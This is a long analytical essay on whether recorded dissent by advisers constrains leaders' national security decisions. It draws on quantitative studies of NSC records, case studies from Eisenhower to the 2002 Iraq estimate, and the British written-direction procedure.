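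Dissent was less frequent under Johnson and Nixon, which fits historians' accounts of how both men restricted debate. Part of the difference could come from the form of the records. Nixon's informal records average 70 speech acts each and Eisenhower's 10. In a transcript, a two-word question can count as a separate speech act, whereas written minutes often compress several minutes of talk into one paragraph. The same quarrel can therefore produce a lower percentage of dissent in a transcript, because the transcript contains many other short remarks.

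### Advisers' views and presidents' decisions

Research assistants next identified every substantive decision in the full collection. A decision counted as substantive if the president had approved it and it could have had observable effects on foreign policy, such as moving troops, raising military spending or opening negotiations. The assistants classified each one as conflictual or cooperative and identified its target. Sending arms to the Chinese Nationalists, for example, was cooperative toward the Nationalists and conflictual toward the Chinese Communists. Of the 950 decisions toward adversaries, 702 were conflictual and 248 cooperative.

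For each meeting, the researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Suppose one adviser scores 0.8 and another 0.4. If they speak equally often the group scores 0.6, but if the first makes three-quarters of the remarks it scores 0.7. The main model then has the form

log(expected conflictual decisions) = a + β·H + controls

where H is the group's weighted score, a is a constant and β is the strength of the relationship. The controls include the agenda, the number of people present, their departments and experience, and recent challenges to the United States.

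With everything else held fixed, moving from the least to the most hawkish group of advisers more than triples the expected number of conflictual decisions. That comparison uses the two extremes, and the average meeting produced only 0.26 conflictual decisions. A model in the appendix better shows the effect of an ordinary difference. The coefficient is 0.188, so a rise of one standard deviation in the advisers' hawkishness multiplies the expected number by e^0.188, or about 1.21. This increase of about a fifth, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 36 per cent, is still considerable in matters of war and peace.

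The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions. When the team replaced its own scores for six presidents with ratings by 14 historians and political scientists, more hawkish presidents made fewer conflictual decisions in some models. Eight presidents are too few to support a general conclusion, since one unusual president can shift the result. The appendix also reports stronger results for leaders in informal meetings, which presidents control more.

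These findings are good evidence that advisers have influence, but much weaker evidence that they constrain presidents, because the researchers did not record what the president preferred before each meeting. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate advisers who supplied a view the president lacked from advisers who changed a view he already held. A hawkish group might also sway a president because it could damage him politically, as Saunders describes, but Jost and colleagues did not test for that. They propose that advisers matter because leaders need their counsel, and present this as an addition to Saunders's account.

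The rules for coding decisions also exclude some of the most likely examples of constraint. A call for further study does not count as a substantive decision. If a president meant to approve an air strike but heard an objection and sent the plan back for three more months of work, the dataset would contain no decision from that meeting, even though the objection delayed him. The dataset would also omit a plan that the president dropped without a formal decision.

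The collection also excludes meetings without the president, such as the July 1977 meeting at which Harold Brown agreed to do more work on his NATO study. Advisers may settle many disputes in such meetings, so the president may receive a proposal already altered to meet an objection he never hears. Every meeting in the collection left a record, so the study has no unrecorded meetings for comparison.

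### Did presidents choose the answers?

The most serious objection to the main result is that a president who already wants conflict might appoint hawks, or invite them to the meeting where he plans to approve it. The advisers' hawkishness would then predict the decision without causing it.

On appointments, the researchers reply that hawkishness varied far more within each administration than between administrations. They put the ratio of within-administration to between-administration variation at between 5.6 and 27 to 1. The correlations they report, 0.037 to 0.179, imply about 4.6 to 26, which still supports their point. The relationship also remained in models that compare each president's meetings only with his other meetings, which removes the effect of any fixed preference for hawkish advisers.

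They coded the agenda topic of every speech act and controlled for it, in case presidents invited hawks to discuss particular subjects. They repeated the analysis of formal meetings using only the Council's principals, who were obliged to attend. In another test they left out the meetings and compared the principals' hawkishness in each month with the country's involvement in militarised disputes. Both tests gave similar results. Hawkish presidents' advisers also talked less about violence and threats, the opposite of what one would expect if presidents had been choosing attendees who shared their outlook.

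Together, the replies make it unlikely that appointments and invitations explain the whole result, but they don't rule out the possibility that the president's own inclination had already changed. A control for the agenda can show that a meeting was about Laos, but not whether the president had begun to favour sending troops there. If he had, he might call on the hawks in the room more often, and their larger share of the speech acts would then result from his decision. The tests that use only principals also leave this possibility open, since a president can replace a principal who no longer agrees with him.

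### What office an adviser holds and what reaches the agenda

Officials' jobs may matter as much as their personal outlook. Political scientists have long debated whether "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that diplomats argue for diplomacy and defence officials for force. In a separate study, Schub tested this idea using records from 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administrations, when presidents considered using force abroad. The 5,404 speech acts he analysed include memorandums to the president as well as remarks in meetings the president attended, so they cover some written advice that meeting records alone miss.

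Schub found that an adviser's office affected the information they gave but not the policy they favoured. State Department officials talked more than others about an adversary's politics, such as its domestic unity and its willingness to keep fighting, and they expressed more uncertainty. But civilian officials at State were as likely as those at Defense to take the more aggressive position. To measure the information advisers gave, he trained software on 475 texts that he had classified by hand, and it sorted them correctly 88 per cent of the time in testing. He judged policy positions by reading the documents, because the same words can be hawkish in one crisis and dovish in another. For example, proposing conventional force is the cautious option if everyone else wants to use nuclear weapons.

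Schub's result is compatible with the larger study's finding that advisers' personal backgrounds predict what they recommend. It also implies that a president who keeps the State Department out of a meeting may miss warnings about how an enemy's population or government will behave, even if nobody at State would have opposed the plan. He measured the advice but not the president's response, so his data cannot show whether such warnings constrained anyone.

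Advisers can object in the Council only to matters that come before it. Snyder (2025) compiled the agendas of 1,010 formal Council meetings between 1947 and January 1993, which contained 2,738 items. Of the 901 meetings held during an international crisis, only 236 had an ongoing crisis on the agenda. When a crisis was on the agenda, the Council took up about 0.6 fewer other issues per meeting, after controls. Presidents also brought slightly more crisis business to the Council when their own party controlled Congress, which suggests that political conditions affect what advisers can object to there.

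Snyder coded the issues but not who took which side, so his dataset contains no measure of dissent. It also leaves out informal meetings, where presidents sometimes make the important decisions. In June 1948, four days after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Truman met his secretaries of state and defense and decided that the United States would stay in the city. He did not hold a formal Council meeting on the crisis until 1 July.

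Researchers disagree on how many formal National Security Council meetings took place. Snyder lists 46 for Kennedy, while Jost and his colleagues list 89, perhaps because they include meetings of the Council's Executive Committee, which Kennedy set up during the Cuban missile crisis. Both list 41 for Carter, but the White House's history lists ten. Any rate of dissent per formal meeting would depend on which count a researcher used.

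### When leaders heed advisers

A safeguard does little if it works only on leaders who are already inclined to listen. The appendix to the large study tests two conditions that might make presidents more or less responsive.

An adviser's influence may depend on the president's experience, the subject of Saunders's *No Substitute for Experience*, since an experienced president might be harder to sway. It may also depend on how far apart the president's and adviser's views are, though theories differ on the direction of this effect. Psychological research suggests that people respond most to advice they already agree with, which would make hawkish presidents most responsive to hawks. Saunders's political argument implies the opposite, because a president with a dovish reputation has the most to fear from a hawkish adviser's public opposition.

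Neither condition made a statistically significant difference. Jost and colleagues take this as support for their view that advisers can influence presidents of every kind, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. For the gap in views, the 95 per cent interval runs from about -0.05 to 0.13, compared with an average adviser effect of 0.19 in the same model. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, or with hawkish advisers having substantially more effect on a president who is himself more hawkish than average.

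Newer research pays more attention to how leaders control the advice they receive. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of advisers' influence (counsel, control of the agenda and political pressure) and adds that leaders design their decision-making to regulate it. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) reviews the field, organising the findings by how centralised decisions are and by what leaders look for when they select officials. *Foreign Policy Appointments* presents a formal model of the selection problem, in which a leader picks an appointee while anticipating the effect that person will have in a crisis. *Organizing Mistrust* (Tallo, 2025) examines the same problem after the appointment, when leaders need professionals' expertise but fear that they will obstruct them.

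If leaders arrange all this in advance, the average effect of advice may be a poor guide to what happens when a leader and an objector are both determined, because such a leader will often have prevented the meeting.

Researchers have also not settled which adviser prevails when several disagree. SRH's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), the announcement of an online talk, describes policymaking as a "battle of the advisers" in which disposition and effort give some an advantage. The archival work behind these projects continues. *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer 2026), the summary of a talk Kertzer gave at MIT in April, refers to datasets drawn from nearly 700,000 pages of minutes, transcripts and briefing papers.

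### Coding constraint directly

Researchers could use the same archives to test whether dissent constrains presidents, but they would have to organise the data by proposal instead of by meeting. A proposal may pass through several memorandums and meetings before a president approves or drops it, and an objection at any stage could alter it. The table restates the four questions for establishing constraint as items to code, adds the objection's form and readers, and applies them all to the 1955 dispute over the Geneva paper.

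| What to code | Possible values | The Geneva paper |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's preference before the objection | None, tentative or firm, with a dated source | Unknown from the published page |
| The objection | Who made it, and to which part of the plan | The Joint Chiefs wanted more warnings about Soviet intentions |
| Its form and readers | Spoken, minuted, or written by the objector, and who received it | Paragraphs submitted for a Council paper |
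| What happened to the plan | Unchanged, altered, made conditional, delayed or abandoned | Eisenhower accepted the warnings and asked for a balancing statement |
| Other explanations | New intelligence, allies, Congress, cost, or the leader's own doubts | He had no particular objection to the warnings |

The Chiefs probably influenced the paper, but the last row makes this a poor example of constraint. Eisenhower also remarked that he and his secretary of state weren't naive enough to think the Soviets had turned from devils into angels, so the warnings may not have made him give up anything he wanted.

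With enough proposals coded this way, a researcher could take those on which the president had a firm preference and compare how often he retreated with and without an objection. But advisers are more likely to object to bad plans, which presidents may abandon anyway, so the comparison could make dissent look more powerful than it is. Meetings that a likely objector missed for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a trip abroad, would help, because the absence didn't depend on the quality of the plan.

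To isolate the effect of writing an objection down, the researcher would also need objections that never entered the official record, some of which could come from diaries and tapes. The coder who judges the president's original preference should not know the final decision, because a coder who knows that the president later changed course can easily read hesitation into his earlier words.

Reading thousands of files this closely would take years, so researchers may turn to software. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) uses scores from a model that Tsang and Yang trained to detect the language of dissent in transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. The scores cover 8,021 appearances by individual speakers at 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018. The committee decides by vote, so its dissenters are in a different position from presidential advisers, but the work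 shows that disagreement can be scored speaker by speaker over several decades. From 1994 to 2018, participants' dissent in the transcripts had a quarterly correlation of 0.70 with the paper's own index built from the committee's minutes. The two measures share only about half their variation, so a study that relied on minutes alone could misjudge when disagreement rose and fell.

Prompts can also bias coding by software. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a language model to classify whether each of Schub's texts contains political content, and one of its prompts includes a summary of his argument that foreign policy officials emphasise politics. That summary may bias the model towards the expected answer. The risk would be greater in a study of constraint, because coders would have to judge what a president wanted and why he changed his mind, which are harder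 to infer from a document than its topic.

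## Five national security decisions traced through their records

To find out whether an objection changed a plan, an investigator has to trace the decision through its records, because averages across thousands of meetings cannot show the effect of a single objection. The answer can depend on which records survive.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows the risk of relying on memoirs. For years, readers knew the debates of the ExComm, the group of advisers President Kennedy convened during the crisis, largely from what its members wrote afterwards. In the best-known account, *Thirteen Days*, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, portrayed himself as a dove. But the president had secretly taped the meetings. Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes. He recalls in History News Network's *The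 Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that he had assumed the conventional accounts were fundamentally accurate. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, however, he concludes that Robert Kennedy was a consistent hardliner who preferred air strikes to a naval blockade. The tapes also cast doubt on the memoirs of many other members, according to American Diplomacy's review of the book, *Myth versus Reality* (2013).

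Anyone who relied on *Thirteen Days* to identify dissenters would therefore have put the attorney general on the wrong side. The published transcripts of the tapes also contained errors, and in 2003 the head of the centre responsible for them announced a website where outside scholars could amend them, according to History News Network. The tapes are also incomplete. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy and a few advisers agreed in an untaped conversation that his brother would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

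### Eisenhower's split papers

Eisenhower's National Security Council worked from drafts by its Planning Board, a group of departmental officials. When the departments could not agree, the Board set out the rival texts side by side. NSC 162, a draft of basic policy towards the Soviet Union dated 30 September 1953, contained several such splits, labelled "Side A" and "Side B". The president's special assistant, Robert Cutler, took the Council through them one at a time on 7 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

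| Dispute | Side A | Side B | What the Council adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | Soviet hostility and military power | Soviet power, and damage to the American economy from within | An opening that names both aims, and a modified version of B's paragraph on the economy |
| Effect of taxes on growth | They tend to restrict incentives | They already restrict incentives seriously | Nothing; the Council dropped the paragraph |
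| Paying for security | Keep or raise taxes if necessary | Move towards a balanced budget by cutting spending | Two paragraphs from A and one from B |
| Economic aid | Cut it only if American trade policy lets allies earn the money instead | Cut it whatever happens to trade policy | A revised text tying aid to American interests |
| Military aid to Europe | Cut it only as fast as European economies can take over | Do not make cuts depend mainly on that | A's text, with American security interests setting the pace |
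| Troops overseas | A major withdrawal now would seriously weaken the alliance | Decide early whether to start bringing most of them home | Paragraphs from both sides, without the one on withdrawal |
| Settlements with Moscow | Ease tensions and reassure Soviet leaders | Keep up pressure that does not gravely risk general war | A's first sentence, followed by revised paragraphs |
| Purpose of pressure | Mainly to make Moscow readier to negotiate | That, among other purposes | B's text |

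This format let Eisenhower see disagreements before officials had bargained them away, which Carter later complained he could not do. It did not show who held each position. When Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson asked who was on each side, Eisenhower replied that he would prefer not to know, because the Council would work better if nobody's identity was an issue. The anonymity was incomplete, since Cutler named the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget as Side B on the budget.

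In one case the paper presented President Eisenhower with an argument that his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had not been making. Dulles had to ask his own planning chief, Robert Bowie, whether Side A's text on settlements was the State Department's position, and Bowie said it was. Eisenhower remarked with a smile that Dulles did not usually talk to him that way.

Eisenhower had no settled preference on most of these questions for the objectors to constrain. He leaned towards the Treasury on the danger of long-term military spending, but then joked during the argument about taxes that he now seemed to be with Side A. Outside pressure may explain some of his sympathy for Side B, since he complained of the "daily beating" he took from advocates of a balanced budget. He got his way where he had a firm view. He said he would never agree to Side B's reduction in military aid while the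 United States was trying to add twelve German divisions to Europe's defences, and the Council started from Side A's text.

The clearest test came three weeks later, over the wording of the Board's revised draft. It called for a strong military posture "with emphasis on" the capacity for massive retaliation, while the Joint Chiefs wanted "to include emphasis on". The choice affected which services would get money, though Eisenhower at first called the argument highly academic. The chief of naval operations, Admiral Robert Carney, warned that the Board's wording gave first priority to the retaliatory force. He said the Chiefs could not reshape the rest of the armed forces on that basis while the country's commitments abroad stayed the same. Wilson supported him. The treasury secretary answered that accepting the Chiefs' version would mean abandoning the attempt at a new strategy. Eisenhower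 kept the Board's wording because he thought no deterrent compared with the power to retaliate.

Cutler then asked whether the record of action, the Council's short official list of decisions, should note the Defense Department's dissent. Eisenhower answered "with considerable warmth" that he would tolerate no notice of a dissent by the Chiefs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). He said that they were his advisers and that he made the decisions. If they still thought the wording harmful after a suitable interval, he expected them to come and tell him, and he would reconsider.

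The National Security Council (1953) issued the final paper the next day as NSC 162/2, which keeps the phrase "with emphasis". According to its covering note, the secretary of defense should bring the paragraph back if his department finds that it harms national security. Eisenhower had turned a recorded dissent into a right to reopen the question. A careful reader of the note might guess that the department had objected, but would not learn that the Chiefs had proposed different wording and lost.

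He may have had a practical reason. At the earlier meeting, Dulles had warned that departmental staffs took every word of these papers literally, so a noted dissent could have given the services an excuse to go on as before. The final text also omits the paragraph on bringing troops home. Everyone on 7 October accepted the sense of it, but the Council feared that a leak could alarm the European allies.

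By the four-part test, Eisenhower overrode the Chiefs. His preference, their objection and the unchanged text all appear in papers written at the time. The arguments themselves best explain how he settled the other splits, and the side-by-side format helped by putting them in front of him. He kept the objection he disliked out of the record of action, and nothing in the minutes suggests that a permanent record of the objections worried him enough to change a policy.

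### George Ball and Hubert Humphrey on Vietnam

George Ball, the under secretary of state, is the best-known internal opponent of the American war in Vietnam. He is also the main example of a "domesticated" dissenter in Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968), the source of the charge that Alexander George cited. Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966, included himself in the criticism and admitted that he had enjoyed hearing his White House superior call him his "favorite dove". He also conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

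Ball objected less often than his reputation suggests. White (2007), in *Going to War in Vietnam*, finds that Ball said nothing in November 1963 when Johnson, two days into his presidency, told a small group of advisers that he would not lose in Vietnam. In August 1964, Ball helped draft the Tonkin Gulf resolution, in which Congress let Johnson use military force in Southeast Asia as he saw fit. He didn't oppose the sustained bombing of North Vietnam when the Council discussed it on 8 February 1965. White thinks Ball was selective about when he objected in order to protect his influence.

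Ball's first long written objection took months to reach Johnson. In September 1964, Johnson had asked Ball to act as critic of the case for a more aggressive policy. On 5 October, Ball finished a 67-page memorandum arguing that bombing the North would fail and draw in American troops, and recommending negotiation. He sent it to the secretaries of state and defense, Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, and to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. He did not send it to Johnson because he did not want to distract him during the election campaign. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that nobody discussed it formally until 7 November. Ball later recalled that McNamara had treated it like "a poisonous snake" and as close to treason.

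Johnson first saw the paper in late February 1965, after Ball gave a copy to the president's aide Bill Moyers. According to Moyers, Johnson found it fascinating and wanted to know why he had not read it before. By then he had authorised the bombing campaign Ball had opposed in it. For more than four months, Ball's written dissent could not constrain the president, because only the men he criticised in it had read it.

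Ball then wrote more often, and directly to Johnson. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, a memorandum of 1 July 1965, he warned that heavy casualties would start a nearly irreversible process, after which the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. He thought humiliation more likely than achieving those objectives. That evening, Bundy advised the president to "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal. Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews print this advice beside a telephone call from the following morning in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*. Bundy's advice is the best evidence for Thomson's charge, because he was planning a respectful hearing for a proposal he wanted the president to reject.

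The call suggests that Johnson was less certain than Bundy. He told McNamara that the proposals had depressed him. He asked whether the United States could be sure of winning even with everything it had, or whether a few guerrillas could keep the war going indefinitely. He also admitted that he had not intended to commit so many ground troops when he asked Congress for the Tonkin resolution. He seems to have been determined not to lose South Vietnam but unsure about the means.

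On 21 July, the advisers met to consider McNamara's plan to raise American forces to about 175,000. Johnson's aide Jack Valenti wrote the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* by hand. Before the president arrived, one of the two Bundy brothers in the room suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a "statement of total unanimity". Johnson then came in and asked whether anyone thought they should not do what the memorandum proposed.

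Ball said he foresaw "a perilous voyage" but was committed if the decision was to go ahead. Johnson replied that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing another course, and called a second meeting that afternoon so that Ball could offer one. At that meeting, Ball said flatly that the United States could not win. He showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in the Korean War to public support, and predicted growing pressure to strike harder at the North as losses rose. He proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He expected Hanoi to take control afterward.

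Johnson immediately took up one of these points, telling McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to think seriously about whether Western soldiers could win in jungles and rice paddies without good intelligence. But he would not accept the consequences of leaving, and asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball answered that it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to fail to defeat guerrillas.

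More facts would probably not have settled the disagreement between Ball and his colleagues. The Pentagon's secret history of the war, excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, includes an assessment by McNamara's aide John McNaughton, who attributed 70 per cent of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat. Ball would accept a certain but limited humiliation to avoid the risk of a much greater one. His colleagues weighed the two differently, and Johnson sided with them. After leaving office, Johnson wrote in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)* that they had all shared Ball's anxieties, but that Ball had not produced a convincing case or a viable alternative.

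Ball tried once more through Johnson's friend Clark Clifford, who read Ball's memorandums overnight and repeated many of their arguments to the president at Camp David. On 28 July, Johnson announced that more troops would go. He did not call up the reserves, although McNamara had recommended it. Fear of Congress explains this better than Ball's objections do. In the call of 2 July, McNamara had said that a call-up would almost certainly mean going back to Congress, and Johnson had worried about a long debate there.

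Johnson also had little to fear from the written record. Ball had promised in front of everyone to support the decision, and he stayed in office until the autumn of 1966. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his first memorandum in July 1972, more than three years after Johnson left the White House. In terms of the earlier illustration, the chance of disclosure while it could still hurt the president was close to zero.

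In an interview held by the LBJ Library (1969), McGeorge Bundy said that if Johnson had chosen Ball's course over Rusk's, the decision would have stood. He added that he and McNamara were used to decisions that departed from their advice. Bundy had reason to put the responsibility on the president, and he could not speak for the Joint Chiefs or Congress. But if he was right, Johnson heard Ball's objection, was free to accept it, and overrode it because he disagreed.

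Vice President Hubert Humphrey fared worse. In mid-February 1965, he sent Johnson a memorandum that argued partly from politics, where he had the most standing. He wrote that the administration had just won a landslide and would never be able to get out at less political risk. Johnson did not ask him for more. After the months of exclusion already described, Humphrey returned to favour as a defender of the war.

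The contrast between Ball and Humphrey doesn't establish why Johnson treated them differently. Ball had been invited to dissent and Humphrey had not, which fits Thomson's theory. But Humphrey was also an independent politician with a following in Congress and the party, so his opposition would have hurt Johnson more if it had become public. Saunders's argument implies that presidents have the most reason to silence or satisfy this kind of objector, and Johnson took the easier course of silencing him.

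The minutes do not conclusively show whether the hearing was staged or real, because a president would have asked Ball for his alternative and called another meeting whether he wanted political cover or was honestly in doubt. William Bundy later recalled that Johnson saw McNamara and Rusk privately between the two sessions on 21 July, but the editors of the official documents found no other record of what they said.

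### Carter's plan to withdraw from South Korea

Of the five cases, Carter's retreat over South Korea is the strongest evidence that dissent constrains leaders, because his original aim was clear. As a candidate, he had promised to bring home the about 32,000 American ground troops stationed there. Within a week of taking office, he ordered an interagency review of Korea policy. Officials who took part understood that they were being asked how to withdraw the troops, not whether to.

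The Joint Chiefs objected inside the review and proposed removing only 7,000 troops by 1982. Carter overrode them with a directive on 5 May 1977 that ordered one combat brigade out by the end of 1978, a second by the middle of 1980, and the rest later. Two weeks later, the *Washington Post* quoted Major General John Singlaub, the chief of staff of American forces in Korea, as saying that the withdrawal would lead to war. Carter summoned him to Washington and removed him from his post, and neither the Chiefs' written objection nor Singlaub's public one had yet changed the president's plan.

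Carter began delaying the plan in April 1978, when he postponed most of the first brigade's departure and let only one combat battalion leave that year. He had promised to compensate South Korea with military equipment, but Congress, which was investigating South Korean bribery of its members, had not approved the transfer.

Meanwhile, Army analysts had been counting North Korea's forces again from aerial photographs. They concluded that its army was much larger and better armed than earlier estimates. The findings leaked to the press in January 1979, and Carter soon halted further withdrawals while his staff reviewed the policy again. At a tense summit in Seoul that summer, his senior advisers pressed him to give way. On 20 July he announced that he would suspend the withdrawal of combat forces until 1981, and it never resumed.

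The preferred policy was therefore delayed and then suspended. The Chiefs' recorded dissent alone does not explain this, because Carter had read their advice in 1977 and rejected it. By 1979, both the evidence behind the objection and the number of people outside the executive who shared it had changed. Congress caused the first delay before the new intelligence estimate became public, so the estimate cannot explain the whole retreat.

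The estimate may not even have convinced Carter, who later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he suspected officials had doctored the figures, though he could not prove it. If he felt that way in 1979, the estimate mattered mainly because it was politically hard to keep withdrawing troops after newspapers had reported a larger enemy. The original objection may still have helped, because it gave Congress and the press an expert position to support and kept officials looking for reasons to reopen the question. But it took two years and several allies to succeed.

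### The Politburo's decision on Afghanistan

The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, discussed sending troops to Afghanistan twice in 1979 and left very different records. In March, after a garrison mutinied in the city of Herat, the members debated for three days, and the minutes record their arguments at length. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union could save the Afghan revolution only with its own troops, which he thought unacceptable. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that an invasion would destroy years of work on relations with the West. Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, agreed, and Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Afghan leader that the Soviet Union would not send troops.

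By December, Andropov and Gromyko had joined the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, in proposing the invasion. Hafizullah Amin had ordered the killing of his rival, the Afghan leader whose request they had refused, and Andropov had warned Brezhnev that Amin might turn to the Americans. Their recorded objections from nine months earlier did not stop them, and nobody outside the Politburo could read those minutes and ask why they had changed their minds.

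This time the objectors were soldiers. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, argued against the operation, and Ustinov told him to carry out orders. This account comes from officers who gave it years later, after the war had become a disaster that no general wanted to be blamed for. The missile crisis is a reason to treat such recollections cautiously, although several officers gave similar accounts.

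The decision of 12 December fills less than a page, in the handwriting of Konstantin Chernenko, a close aide to Brezhnev. Its heading refers to the situation in "A". It approves the "considerations and measures" put forward by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko and makes them responsible for carrying these out, but it does not mention troops, Amin or any argument for or against. The members signed it, but Kosygin's signature is missing. He had opposed intervention in March, but he also missed the meeting, so the missing signature cannot count as a dissent.

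Soviet forces crossed the border in strength on 25 December. Historians have not identified anything that Ogarkov's objection changed. He had no vote to withhold and no one to appeal to, because the leader was ailing, the intervention had three powerful sponsors, and the custom was to sign unanimously. Secrecy shaped the form of the record, which was written so that even an insider who opened the file would learn very little.

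### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In American national intelligence estimates, an agency that disagrees may print its own view under its own name. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons contains a well-documented dissent. Senators had asked for the estimate as they prepared to vote on authorising war, and the agencies wrote its roughly 90 pages in about three weeks.

Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making some effort to get them. But it found no "compelling case" that Iraq had an integrated programme, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. INR and the Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for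 enriching uranium. INR did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it took no position on going to war.

The bureau's main objection appeared in the key judgments at the front of the estimate, where a busy reader could find it. INR's second objection, that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious", appeared more than 80 pages in, at the end of a box about the tubes. The unclassified paper that the CIA released that week reduced the dispute over the tubes to what "some" specialists believed and left out INR's broader objection.

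Few of the people who could have acted on the full estimate read it. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the document, which Congress kept in a secure room. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read further, urged colleagues to read it, and voted against the war. In July 2003, a White House official told reporters that neither President George W. Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate. Bush may still have known about the dispute, because a one-page summary prepared for him reportedly mentioned the disagreement over the tubes.

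The administration's policy did not change. Vice President Dick Cheney had said publicly in August, weeks before the agencies began writing the estimate, that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress authorised force ten days after the date on the estimate. A reader who accepted all of INR's dissent could still have supported the war because of the evidence about chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

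The claim about African uranium allows a small comparison between written and personal objections. That same October, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, telephoned the White House and got a similar claim removed from a presidential speech. His call worked for that speech because he reached the person holding the draft while a sentence could still be easily deleted. But neither his call nor INR's dissent, which was already in print, kept Bush from using the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

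The record constrained nobody before the war, but it served accountability well after the invasion, when searchers found no nuclear programme and the White House declassified parts of the estimate. It helped investigators establish that the agencies had disagreed and which of them had been right.

### Comparing the cases

| Decision | The leader's position beforehand | What happened to the preferred policy | Best explanation |
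|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on massive retaliation, 1953 | Eisenhower favoured "emphasis" | Unchanged, but open to later review | The president preferred the opposing argument |
| Troops for Vietnam, July 1965 | Johnson was firm on not losing, less sure about means | He escalated, without calling up reserves | He disagreed with Ball about the cost of leaving; Congress probably explains the reserves |
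| Withdrawal from South Korea, 1977–79 | Carter was firmly committed | Delayed, then suspended | Pressure from Congress, reinforced by new intelligence |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Brezhnev had refused in March; his own view in December is unclear | The sponsors' plan went ahead | Events in Kabul, and a small group that excluded objectors |
| Iraq estimate, October 2002 | The administration had publicly committed itself to its view of the threat | Unchanged | The dissent had few readers and did not challenge the whole case |

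Only one leader clearly retreated, and he did so after overriding the recorded dissent, when people outside the review body could obstruct him. In Eisenhower's other splits, written disagreement influenced a president who had not made up his mind. This fits the statistical finding that advisers matter on average, since an average includes many undecided leaders.

These five cases cannot show how often dissent succeeds. Historians study Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq because they ended badly, and they remember Ball, Ogarkov and INR because events supported them. Advisers who objected to plans that then went well get less attention, as do those whose memoranda persuaded a president to drop a bad idea, because no war followed to investigate. A success rate based on famous disasters would make leaders seem less receptive to dissent, and dissenters more often right, than they usually are.

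## Government procedures that put objections on record

George Ball's first memorandum stayed for months with the men it criticised, and Eisenhower refused to allow the Joint Chiefs' dissent into the record of action. Some governments limit this kind of discretion with rules that set in advance who must write an objection down, who must answer it or who will read it. Few of these rules let the objector stop the leader.

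### The British written direction

A British minister who wants to spend money despite a formal objection from the department's top official must sign an order to do so. The official, the permanent secretary, is also the department's **accounting officer**, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for the accounting officer to apply:

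- **Regularity** means that the spending has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's consent, and fits the agreed budget.
- **Propriety** means that it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's procedures and expectations.
- **Value for money** means that it achieves the policy's aims at good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing.
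- **Feasibility** means that the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time, without wasting money.

An accounting officer who merely thinks a policy unwise has no ground for a formal objection. If a proposal does fail a standard, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accounting officer tells the minister about the conflict and looks for a way to change the proposal so that it meets the standard.
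2. If that fails and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction and name the standard that the proposal breaches. It is good practice to talk to the Treasury before finalising the request.
3. The minister signs the direction or gives up the plan. An oral order is allowed, but written confirmation must follow promptly.
4. The accounting officer carries out the order "without further ado".
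5. The accounting officer promptly sends the request and the direction to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that covers the department, the Treasury, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office.
6. The accounting officer also publishes both documents on the government's website, unless the public interest requires secrecy. In that case the same people still receive the papers, with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

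A minister who signs a direction has much less control over disclosure than Johnson had over Ball's memorandums. The leader in the earlier illustration could discount a penalty that came only if the plan caused harm, but the minister has to defend the direction to MPs soon after signing it, even if the project later turns out well.

The direction also moves responsibility for the spending from the accounting officer to the minister, but improper spending remains improper, and a court can still find it unlawful. The accounting officer should keep trying to bring the policy up to standard, and should go back to the minister if circumstances change significantly.

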